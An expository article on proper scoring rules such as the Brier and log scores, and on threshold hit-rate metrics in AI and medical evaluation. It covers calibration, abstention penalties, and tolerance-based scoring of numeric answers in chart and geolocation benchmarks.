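# Threshold hit-rate metrics and proper scoring rules in AI evaluation

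## Scoring rules and when they reward an honest probability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of marking the answers. Most benchmarks mark each answer as a success or a failure and publish the share of successes, known generally as a hit rate and often reported under names such as accuracy or pass rate. The cutoff is the line between success and failure, such as the largest permissible error in a numeric answer or the lowest passing grade. Hit rates are easy to compute and compare, but they do not reflect how confident the model was. A model that is almost certain of an answer gets the same mark as one that guesses it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

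Weather forecasters and statisticians faced this problem too, and from about 1950 they developed proper scoring rules to address it. These formulas score a stated probability so that, on average, nobody can do better than by stating the probability they believe.

### Definitions

Suppose that an event either happens (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), and that a forecaster reports a probability q that it will happen. A scoring rule is a function S(q, X) that gives a number to the report once the outcome is in. The forecaster's belief may differ from her report, so it needs its own letter, p. Ahead of the outcome she can weight the two possible scores by how likely she thinks each one is, which gives the expected score of reporting q:

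p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if, for every p, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, q = p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, some dishonest reports may have the same expected score as the honest one. Their definition also covers forecasts of many-valued outcomes and continuous quantities, but the yes-or-no case is enough for much of AI evaluation, because an answer is either correct or not.

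Two strictly proper rules appear throughout the literature. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, (q − X)². It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Higher is better, with a maximum of 0 and no lower limit.

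### A forecaster who believes 70%

Let the forecaster believe that the event has a 70% chance, so p = 0.7. If she reports q, she expects a Brier score of (1 − q)² with probability 0.7 and of q² with probability 0.3. Multiplying out and regrouping gives a formula in two parts:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome and does not depend on her report. It equals 0.21 here and shrinks only if she learns enough to move her belief towards 0 or 1. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting a probability that differs from her belief. The expected score is therefore 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.0.

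If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.61, while reporting 0.9 gives −0.76. Reporting 1.0 gives minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to an outcome she believes has a 30% chance.

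Two simpler rules behave differently. Accuracy with a 50% cutoff counts a hit when the report is on the same side of 0.5 as the outcome. Under the absolute difference rule, the penalty is |q − X|, the distance between report and outcome, and its expected value for this forecaster is 0.7 − 0.4q.

| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute difference (lower is better) | Accuracy, 50% cutoff (higher is better) |
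|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.7 |

The absolute difference is an improper penalty, although it looks sensible. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that a forecaster whose belief is anywhere above one half minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 1.0, even if she is not certain. For any belief below one half, the best report is 0. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a forecasting website, describes an equivalent rule in which higher scores are better and the score equals the probability given to what happened. Someone predicting whether a fair die will show a six should say about 17%, but under this rule that honest report earns 0.72 on average, while a report of 5% earns 0.80.

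A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 has an expected accuracy of 0.7 for any report above one half. Accuracy therefore gives her a reason to report a number above the cutoff, but no reason to prefer 0.7, 1.0 or any other number in that range. Whether this makes accuracy "improper" depends on what we take the report to be, which the next section discusses.

These figures are expected values, not the results of single questions. On any one question, the forecaster who claims 100% has a 70% chance of beating the honest one, with a Brier score of 0 against 0.09. The advantage of honest reporting shows only over many questions, as the average scores approach 0.21 for the honest forecaster and 0.30 for the other.

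### Choosing between proper rules

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one construction produces them. If the sign of the Brier score is flipped so that higher is better, an honest forecaster who believes an event has probability p expects a score of G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is a bowl-shaped curve. If she reports q instead, her expected score is the height at p of the curve's tangent at q. The curve lies above all its tangents, so she does best by reporting p. Her score is S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q) if it doesn't, where G′ is the slope of G. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technically irregular cases, every proper rule has this form for some convex (bowl-shaped) G, and that strictly proper rules are the ones whose G has no straight stretches.

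The choice of the convex function G determines where misreporting lowers the expected score most. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, measures this by the curvature, the second derivative of G. A small misreport lowers the expected score by about half the curvature times the square of the error. The curvature is 2 everywhere for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at even odds and about 101 at 99%. Metaculus notes that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The site limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so nobody there can receive an infinite penalty. MacKay is less concerned about infinite penalties, because they correspond to the bankruptcy of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome.

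With three or more outcomes, the Brier score can favor a forecaster who gave less probability to what happened. MacKay gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 55% to a win, 45% to a draw and 0% to a loss, while another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. The Brier score ranks the second forecaster higher because it also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between the other outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and with more than two outcomes it is essentially the only proper rule with this property. With only two outcomes, the Brier score can't produce such a ranking, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

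### From tornado warnings to a theory

The problem with hit rates became clear in 1884. That spring, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, and he then published the percentage of forecasts that came true. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results and shows that 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%. A tornado followed only 28 of his 100 warnings, and 23 more tornadoes struck where he had forecast none. Two months after Finley's report, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time.

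The arithmetic is the same as for the 50% cutoff. Cancelling all 100 warnings would have lost Finley 28 correct forecasts and gained him 72. But the warnings were informative, because a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a warning as after an all-clear. A 28% chance of a tornado is well worth knowing about, and a rule that rewards only picking the more likely outcome gives no credit for identifying it.

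Stating probabilities would have reversed the ranking. If Finley had given 28% in place of each warning and 0.85% in place of each all-clear, the frequencies his own record shows in hindsight, his average Brier score would have been 0.0153. A flat 0% on every occasion scores 0.0182. His actual forecasts, read as 100% and 0%, score 0.0339, which is his error rate.

Finley's contemporaries instead looked for better measures of yes-or-no forecasts. Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle each proposed one within six months. Peirce's measure is the share of tornadoes that had a warning minus the share of tornado-free occasions that had one. Finley scores 0.523 on it, and always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0.

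Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the squared-error score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that scoring systems drove forecasters to "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out what a forecast will do to the score than what the weather will do. He wanted a scheme that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His score adds up the squared errors for every class of outcome, so for rain or no rain it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, twice the modern figure. In his worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, while a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time, the true frequency in those ten cases, would score 0.42.

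The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published the next year as *Rational Decisions*. Good suggested it as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its link to information theory. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of propriety back at least to this paper, and the word "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and in 1971 Leonard Savage used such rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. The tangent-line construction is usually named after Savage.

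### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 70% to each of many claims, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Calibration can only be assessed over a series of forecasts, and it doesn't measure knowledge. A forecaster who had stated 1.8% on each of Finley's 2,803 occasions would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to take shelter.

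A proper score responds to knowledge as well. MacKay groups forecasts by their stated probability and splits the average Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how widely the groups' observed frequencies spread around f, and so how well the forecaster tells likely cases from unlikely ones. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty. It is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, so 0 means perfect calibration. In Finley's case the uncertainty is 0.0179. The reworked forecasts of 28% and 0.85% have no reliability penalty by construction, and their resolution lowers the score to 0.0153. Calibration error metrics, which some AI benchmarks publish beside accuracy, measure only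 the gap between confidence and frequency.

### Scores as incentives

Unlike a Weather Bureau forecaster, who knew how Brier would score her, an AI model may never be shown the formula a benchmark applies to its answers. The formula can still shape how the model behaves, because people use the score to decide which model to keep.

Gneiting and Raftery describe how to estimate a model's parameters with a scoring rule. A statistician computes the average score of each parameter setting on the data and keeps the best. If the rule is strictly proper and the family of models contains the truth, the chosen setting approaches the true one as the amount of data grows. The procedure does not involve a forecaster's beliefs or motives. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the pre-training of language models, is this procedure with the log score.

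Developers do something similar when they choose between versions of a model by benchmark results, or train a model on tasks scored the same way. Suppose two versions have the same knowledge and are right 70% of the time on a set of questions, but one states 70% confidence and the other states 100%. A developer who selects by Brier score, where lower is better, keeps the honest version, which scores 0.21 against 0.30. Selecting by absolute difference favours the overconfident version. Both versions have the same accuracy, so a developer who selects by accuracy doesn't penalise overconfidence, and any small advantage elsewhere decides the choice. This is a deduction from the formulas, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how heavily developers rely on the score.

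Whether a proper score rewards honesty also depends on how it is used. Rescaling the score or adding a constant leaves it proper, but MacKay warns that a non-linear function of it, such as a winner-takes-all prize, is generally improper. With a few games left in a football tournament, a forecaster in second or third place who believes 55% may do better to announce 100%, because a modest expected loss of score doesn't matter to someone who was not going to win anyway. The leader is tempted to be more cautious. When MacKay was ahead near the end of a tournament in the mathematics department at York, he replaced his own estimates with more cautious ones, which were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities that his nearest rival had been submitting all along. AI developers are in much the same position on a leaderboard where only first place attracts attention, though the gamble is less likely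 to succeed when there are many questions. To reward a weather forecaster by Brier score, MacKay advises making the bonus proportional to the score, because a bonus that starts at some threshold restores the incentive to misreport.

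## In what sense a cutoff metric is improper

A benchmark can apply its cutoff to a stated probability, the size of an error, or the quality of an output. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain counts as having predicted rain if the cutoff is 50%. An estimate of a city's population is a hit if it comes within 5% of the true figure. An essay passes if a grader gives it at least 7 out of 10.

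The definition of a proper scoring rule compares a reported probability with a believed one, so it applies directly only to a cutoff on probability. Someone unsure of a city's population could honestly give the mean, the median or the most likely of the values she considers possible, so "the honest report" has no fixed meaning until the benchmark specifies which one to report. If answers within a tolerance count as correct, her best report is the number whose window of permitted error contains the most probability. A pass mark on essays favours whatever work is most likely to reach it. That incentive may be good or bad, but "proper" and "improper" don't apply to it, because an essay isn't a report of a belief.

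### Accuracy with a 50% cutoff

The forecaster in the previous section, who believed the probability was 70%, expected the same accuracy from every report above 50%. For any belief p, reports on the same side of 0.5 as p have an expected accuracy equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, and reports on the other side have the smaller. Accuracy is proper because no report has a higher expected accuracy than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because many other reports have the same expected accuracy.

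Gneiting and Raftery reach the same conclusion for any number of outcomes. Their zero-one score gives a forecaster one point if the outcome she rated most likely happens, and splits the point if several outcomes tie. In the yes-or-no case, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against p, is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. Each arm is straight, so a forecaster can move her report along it without lowering her expected score.

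Some statisticians nevertheless call accuracy improper. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, did so in a March 2017 blog post, *damage caused by classification*. He has since softened this to "not a strictly proper scoring rule" in the version now on his website, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), although the title still includes "improper".

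Harrell's main evidence is a simulation of 400 people, 57% of whom had the event he was predicting. He generated the outcomes from a formula in which both age and sex mattered, then fitted four models, using age, sex, both or neither. The model that used only age had the highest accuracy, even though standard statistical tests showed that sex was an important predictor. Predicting the event for everybody would have been 57.3% accurate, only slightly worse than the model that used only sex.

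This result is compatible with accuracy being proper. Propriety concerns expected scores, and no model can beat the true probabilities on expected accuracy with a 50% cutoff. With enough people, the model that used both variables would have come close to those probabilities and been at least as accurate as its rivals. It lost in a sample of 400 by chance. The simulation shows how easily chance can decide an accuracy comparison. As Harrell points out, accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the cutoff, and then by 1/N, where N is the number of cases, however small the movement. A model can improve most of its probabilities without moving any of those across the cutoff, and a few unlucky crossings among the rest can still lower its accuracy.

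In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish "semi-proper" measures from "improper" ones. A measure is semi-proper if the correct probabilities get the best expected score but other probabilities can tie with them, and improper if other probabilities can get a better expected score. By their classification, accuracy is semi-proper when the cutoff is 0.5 and improper at any other cutoff.

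### Cutoffs that penalize honesty

In their case study, the statistical model ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often choose advanced surgery over conservative surgery above a cutoff of 10%, because missing a cancer is much worse than operating too extensively on a benign tumour. But accuracy counts the two errors equally. Suppose a tumour has a 30% chance of being malignant. A report of 30% classes it as malignant, which is correct 30% of the time. A report of 5% classes it as benign, which is correct 70% of the time, so with this cutoff, understating the risk raises the expected accuracy.

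This happened with real patients too. In a group of 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than ADNEX's probabilities implied. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a standard recalibration, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy at the 10% cutoff and nearly all the other summary measures of classification got worse. This was probably because the higher probabilities put more women with benign tumours above the cutoff. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one with the worse probabilities.

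Abstention creates a similar problem without any visible cutoff. In a yes-or-no forecast, a low probability for "yes" is a high probability for "no", so the forecaster always has a side worth picking. But a model asked for the date of an obscure battle may give even its best answer only a 10% chance of being right. If the benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that a guess under this kind of grading never scores worse than an abstention. It scores better in expectation whenever it has any chance of being right. The model could also honestly label its best guess as a guess, but this earns the same 0.1 as stating the guess as a fact.

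A benchmark that collects confidence reports could still reward misreporting. Suppose it counts a hit only when the answer is right and the model reports a confidence of at least 0.8. A model that is 60% confident scores 0 if it reports 0.6, but has an expected score of 0.6 if it reports 0.8. This rule is improper in the full sense of the definition, because the report is a probability and, for every belief above 0 and below 0.8, the honest report scores strictly worse than a report of 0.8.

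| Scoring rule | Belief | Honest reply and its expected score | Best alternative and its expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 50% cutoff | 0.7 | Report 0.7: scores 0.7 | Any other report above 0.5: scores 0.7 |
| Accuracy, 10% cutoff | 0.3 | Report 0.3: scores 0.3 | Any report below 0.1: scores 0.7 |
| One point if right, zero if wrong or abstaining | 0.1 | "I don't know": scores 0 | Guess: scores 0.1 |
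| One point if right with stated confidence of at least 0.8, otherwise zero | 0.6 | Report 0.6: scores 0 | Report 0.8 or more: scores 0.6 |

### The break-even rule

A penalty for wrong answers can repair both of the rules in the last two rows. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and an abstention earn 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

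from answering. This is above zero, the value of abstaining, exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That probability is the break-even confidence. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Moon credits Chow (1970) with showing that answering only above such a threshold is optimal.

Answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of t if the penalty for a wrong answer is L = t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model with 60% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 if it answers and does better by abstaining, which scores 0. Some benchmarks create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Multiplying the first set of scores by 1 − t and adding t produces the second set, so the break-even confidence is the same.

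A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time, so if a correct answer earns 1 point, a penalty of one third of a point for a wrong answer makes guessing worth zero on average. Similarly, a rule that gives credit only at a stated confidence of 0.8 or higher needs a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer at that confidence or higher. A model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point from claiming 80% and 0 from reporting 60%.

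Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0, where the break-even confidence is zero. A benchmark that reports only the share of right answers therefore implicitly sets a confidence cutoff of zero, at which a model should always answer.

A penalty only rewards a model for answering when its confidence is above the break-even point and abstaining when it is below. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and the rule gives it no incentive to report the difference. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like accuracy with a 50% cutoff.

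### Proper scores as mixtures of cutoffs

Strictly proper scores come from combining many cutoffs. People may use the same forecast to decide whether to act, for example by treating a patient or cancelling an event, each with their own cutoff c. Acting needlessly incurs a loss of c, and failing to act when action was needed incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the true probability that action is needed is p, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from acting and p(1 − c) from not acting. The first minus the second is c − p, so acting is better exactly when p is above c. Dividing the losses by 1 − c gives the break-even rule again, where a needless action corresponds to a wrong answer with penalty c/(1 − c) and a missed event corresponds to withholding a right answer.

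Now let everybody act on a report of q, and spread the cutoffs evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the people whose cutoffs were above q failed to act. Their costs add up to

∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2

If the event doesn't happen, the people whose cutoffs were below q acted for nothing, and their costs add up to

∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2

In both cases the total is half the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the factor of one half when stating this result but includes it in the proof.

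If each cutoff c has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals become ∫ dc/c from q to 1, which is −ln q, and ∫ dc/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q). These are the log score with its sign flipped. The weight has the same formula as the log score's curvature in the previous section because the curvature at each probability is the weight that the score gives to a cutoff there.

The construction also shows which decisions a dishonest report makes worse. If a forecaster believes 70% and reports 90%, she misleads only people with cutoffs between 0.7 and 0.9, who act when they should not. Each of them loses c − 0.7 on average, and with equal weights on all cutoffs the losses add up to 0.02. This is half the difference between the two reports' expected Brier scores, which are 0.25 for the 90% report and 0.21 for the 70% report. Accuracy puts all its weight on a cutoff of 0.5, where both reports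 lead to the same decision, so the exaggeration doesn't change her expected score.

Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, proved that, apart from technical conditions on continuity, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of single-cutoff scores, and every such mixture is proper. Gneiting and Raftery restate the theorem and add that a score is strictly proper only if every interval of cutoffs, however narrow, has some weight. If an interval has none, a forecaster can move her report within it without changing her score.

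A hit rate based on a probability cutoff is a proper score, with all its weight at that cutoff, if it penalizes missed events and false alarms in the ratio the cutoff implies. Accuracy penalizes both errors equally, so it is proper at a cutoff of 50% but not at 10%. A 10% cutoff makes sense only if a missed event is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

### When the costs of errors are known

Schervish's result is also a good argument for using a single cutoff in some cases. If a hospital needs a forecast for only one kind of decision and has settled how bad each error would be, it gains nothing from a model that does well at other cutoffs, so the right measure puts all the weight on the hospital's own cutoff.

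In the ovarian case, a cutoff of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus c/(1 − c) times the share who are false positives, where c is the cutoff and the multiplier here is 1/9. ADNEX flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours among the 894 women, which gives a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everybody would have scored 0.43, and for nobody, 0. The gain from using the model is about 0.014, equivalent to finding 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 women with no additional unnecessary surgery. A surgeon could not work out this gain from the model's accuracy of 79% or its Brier score.

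Averaging over every cutoff, as the Brier score does, can lead to the wrong choice. Flores and colleagues reran a simulation that Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers had published in 2017 as a criticism of the Brier score. In the simulation, 20% of patients have a disease. A test that rarely gives false alarms but misses many cases has a Brier score of 0.14, the best of all the options. A test that catches nearly every case but gives many false alarms scores 0.41, worse than the 0.20 for declaring everybody healthy. But for a doctor with a cutoff of 5%, the test that catches nearly every case has a net benefit of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for treating everybody and only 0.10 for the test with the best Brier score. This doctor would therefore do better to treat everybody without testing than to use the test with the best Brier score.

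The argument depends on somebody knowing how serious each kind of error is, and on the people who use the forecast agreeing about it. When clinicians from several countries discussed the cutoff for ADNEX, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% cutoff means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and a 40% cutoff means accepting 1.5. Harrell objects in an earlier post, *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), that classifying cases merges prediction with decision-making and stops the person who has to decide from weighing the errors themselves. A probability leaves that judgment to them. Developers of general AI benchmarks are less able than the surgeons to weigh errors, because they rarely know what people will do with a model's answers. An error may be very serious if it concerns a drug dose but hardly matters in a pub quiz.

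### Uncertain costs and current practice

Flores and colleagues classify the common metrics by whether the cutoff is fixed or uncertain, and by whether the decisions are independent or limited in number, as when a clinic can see only K patients.

| | Fixed cutoff | Uncertain cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | Accuracy, net benefit | Brier score, log score |
| Limited to K cases | Precision and recall among the K chosen | AUC-ROC, AUC-PR |

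Precision is the share of chosen cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that are chosen. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. AUC-PR summarizes precision and recall across all cutoffs. Both AUC metrics depend only on how the model ranks the cases, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave them unchanged.

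The two groups disagree about AUC-ROC. Van Calster and colleagues include it in their core set of measures, as a test of how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones, and pair it with a calibration plot and net benefit. Flores and colleagues would restrict it to choices under a limited budget. They object that, for independent decisions, it averages over cutoffs using weights that come from the model's own scores, which contain no information about how bad each error is. The disagreement matters less if readers see all three of Van Calster's measures than if they see only AUC-ROC.

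For independent decisions with partly known costs, Flores and colleagues propose averaging over a bounded range of cutoffs. An evaluator raises forecasts below the range to its lower end, lowers forecasts above it to its upper end, computes the Brier score, and subtracts the score that a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment. The result is proportional to the average cost of the decisions within the range. In the simulation with the two tests, with a range of 5% to 20%, the test that catches nearly every case scores 0.12 and its rival scores 0.18, where lower is better.

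Flores and colleagues also tried the method on breast cancer. The drug tamoxifen can prevent the disease in women at high risk, but authorities differ on whether the cutoff for treatment should be a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The study compared four prediction models, one of which had been tuned to a 2% cutoff during training. Over all cutoffs, the tuned model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662, so someone choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the most useful model for this decision. Moderate changes to the range did not alter the ranking.

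Restricting the cutoffs to a bounded range means the score is no longer strictly proper. With a range of 5% to 20%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% can report anything from 0 to 5% without hurting their score. The method also assumes that a treatment carries the same burden whether or not the patient needs it, and that the harm of a missed case doesn't change with the cutoff. The equivalent for a question-answering benchmark would be to average over a range of penalties for wrong answers. For example, cutoffs from 50% to 90% correspond to penalties from 1 to 9 points.

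Few machine-learning researchers use a proper score that covers more than one cutoff. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, list the metrics reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% of those at ICML, a large general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% of those at FAccT, which focuses on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 78.8% reported AUC-ROC and 33.6% accuracy. The Brier score and log loss each appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. A stronger model confirmed the pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between accuracy and the proper scores.

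Software defaults may be part of the reason. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the standard scoring command for classifiers returns accuracy with a fixed 50% cutoff. *SLEP025* (Lorentzen, 2025) proposed replacing accuracy with a rescaled Brier score, which compares a model's squared error with the error from always predicting the average. Lorentzen preferred this to the log score because some classifiers output only a yes or a no, and for them a single mistake would make the log penalty infinite, while the Brier score would stay finite. The project rejected the proposal, which would have given users about two years to adapt.

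## Numeric answers counted as hits within a tolerance

When a benchmark question has a numeric answer, developers rarely require an exact match and instead accept any answer within a tolerance. The model submits one number without a probability, so its hit rate depends on which number it submits when it is unsure.

### Three rules in current use

*ChartQA* (2022), a benchmark of questions about charts, counts a numeric answer as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. Its developers wanted to forgive small errors that arose when software extracted the data from a chart. The rule is still in use for models that read the image directly. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) states it as

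|y − a| / max(|y|, 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05

where y is the true value and a is the answer. The 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero, so if the true value is zero, the permitted error is practically zero too. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists nine earlier papers that use the same 5%.

A percentage tolerance works poorly for years, since 5% of 2008 is about 100 years. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 and 2008 count as the same answer under a 5% tolerance. It allows 5% error only for values that a reader must estimate from the chart, and none for values printed on it. *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years and keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers.

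Photo geolocation, or working out where a picture was taken, uses several tolerances. *SpotAgent* (2026) reports the share of photos that a model places within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km of the true location. Its own system places 14.12% of one standard test set within 1 km and 40.36% within 25 km. The choice of distance can change the ranking. GRE and GLOBE are two earlier systems in the same comparison, and GRE is ahead at 1 km (11.3% against 9.84%), behind at 25 km (35.3% against 40.18%) and ahead again at 2,500 km (85.7% against 82.38%).

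*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has 403 tasks in which an AI agent uses scientific tools to answer questions about weather, crops, floods and similar subjects. It sets a separate tolerance for each quantity, equal to the largest of three numbers: a fixed amount, a percentage of the true value, and a minimum for that type of quantity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model tested, had a hit rate of 22.9%.

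### The best answer under a tolerance

Suppose a model has to predict the day of an event, and an answer counts as a hit if it is within two days of the truth. The model gives a 45% chance to day 10 and spreads the other 55% evenly over the 51 days from day 30 to day 80. Answering "day 10" has a 45% chance of a hit. An answer in the later period has at most a 5.4% chance, because it covers at most five of the 51 days. The mean of the model's distribution is about day 35 and the median is day 34, so both are much worse answers than day 10.

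*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows that, in general, if a rule accepts errors up to c, the best answer is the midpoint of a modal interval, which is an interval of length 2c that contains the most probability. Day 10 is the midpoint of such an interval here, but any answer from day 8 to day 12 would do equally well, because each is within two days of day 10.

The midpoint can be a value to which the model assigns zero probability. With a tolerance of ten days, the best answer in the example is day 20, even though the model gives that day no probability. The window from day 10 to day 30 contains 46.1% of the probability, slightly more than day 10 alone.

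Under some rules, an answer counts as a hit if it is within a factor of k of the truth. Gneiting takes an example from survival analysis, where a prediction of two months counts as reasonable if the patient dies between one and four months later, a factor of two either way. Taking logarithms turns this into a fixed tolerance of ln k, so the best answer is the midpoint of the modal interval on the log scale, which is the geometric mean of the interval's ends on the original scale. With a factor of two, the best answer in our example is again day 20, which covers days 10 to 40 and has a 56.9% chance of a hit. Day 40, which covers the whole later period, has a 55% chance.

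The 5% rule for charts works almost the same way. A positive answer a is a hit if the true value lies between a/1.05 and a/0.95, and the ratio between those two ends is the same for every a. To have the best chance of a hit, an unsure model should therefore find the most probable range with that ratio and answer 5% above its lower end.

In geolocation, the best answer for the 25 km hit rate is the centre of the circle of 25 km radius that contains the most probability. If a model splits its probability between two cities 300 km apart, it should name the more likely one. For the 200 km hit rate, it should name the point halfway between them, which is 150 km from each and so counts as a hit for either city. No single answer is best at both distances, yet geolocation papers compute all their hit rates from one set of coordinates. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how their answers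 will be scored and, if several scores call for different answers, letting them submit one for each.

### Confidence and near misses

A tolerance also hides how much probability a model gave its answer. Suppose a second model gives day 10 a 95% chance and spreads the remaining 5% over days 30 to 80. Both models answer "day 10". If the event happens on day 10 in 45% of such cases, both have a hit rate of 45%, which does not show that the second model gave day 10 a 95% chance.

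The hit rate also doesn't measure the size of a miss, so a miss of three days counts the same as a miss of sixty. Nguyen and colleagues report a second score that gives partial credit. An answer within the tolerance earns 1, and the credit halves for each further tolerance-width of error, so an error of twice the tolerance earns 1/2 and an error of three times the tolerance earns 1/4. With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rises from 22.9 to 28.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 15.2 to 21.2. The six frontier models in the study rank in the same order on both scores.

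### Smoothing the cutoff

Partial credit can change which answer has the highest expected score. Suppose a model gives 40% to day 10, 30% to day 30 and 30% to day 35, and the tolerance is two days. No answer is within two days of both later dates, so day 10 has the best chance of a hit, at 40%. Under the partial-credit formula, day 10 still scores 0.40 on average, but day 32 scores 0.51, because it gets full credit if the event happens on day 30 and 0.71 if it happens on day 35.

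The conflict does not arise when a belief is symmetric around a single peak, like a bell curve, because the mean, the median and the midpoint of the modal interval then coincide. Gneiting cites a theorem by Granger (1969) that, for such beliefs, this common value is the best answer under any penalty that treats errors in both directions alike and is smallest when the error is zero.

However, no smoothed version can replace the original if beliefs can have any shape. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved for both continuous quantities and whole numbers that the hit-or-miss rule is essentially the only score under which the midpoint of the modal interval is always the best answer. "Essentially" allows for rescaling the score, adding a term that depends only on the outcome, and changing the score in cases that have zero probability. This uniqueness is unusual,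 because many scores have the mean as their best answer, and many have the median.

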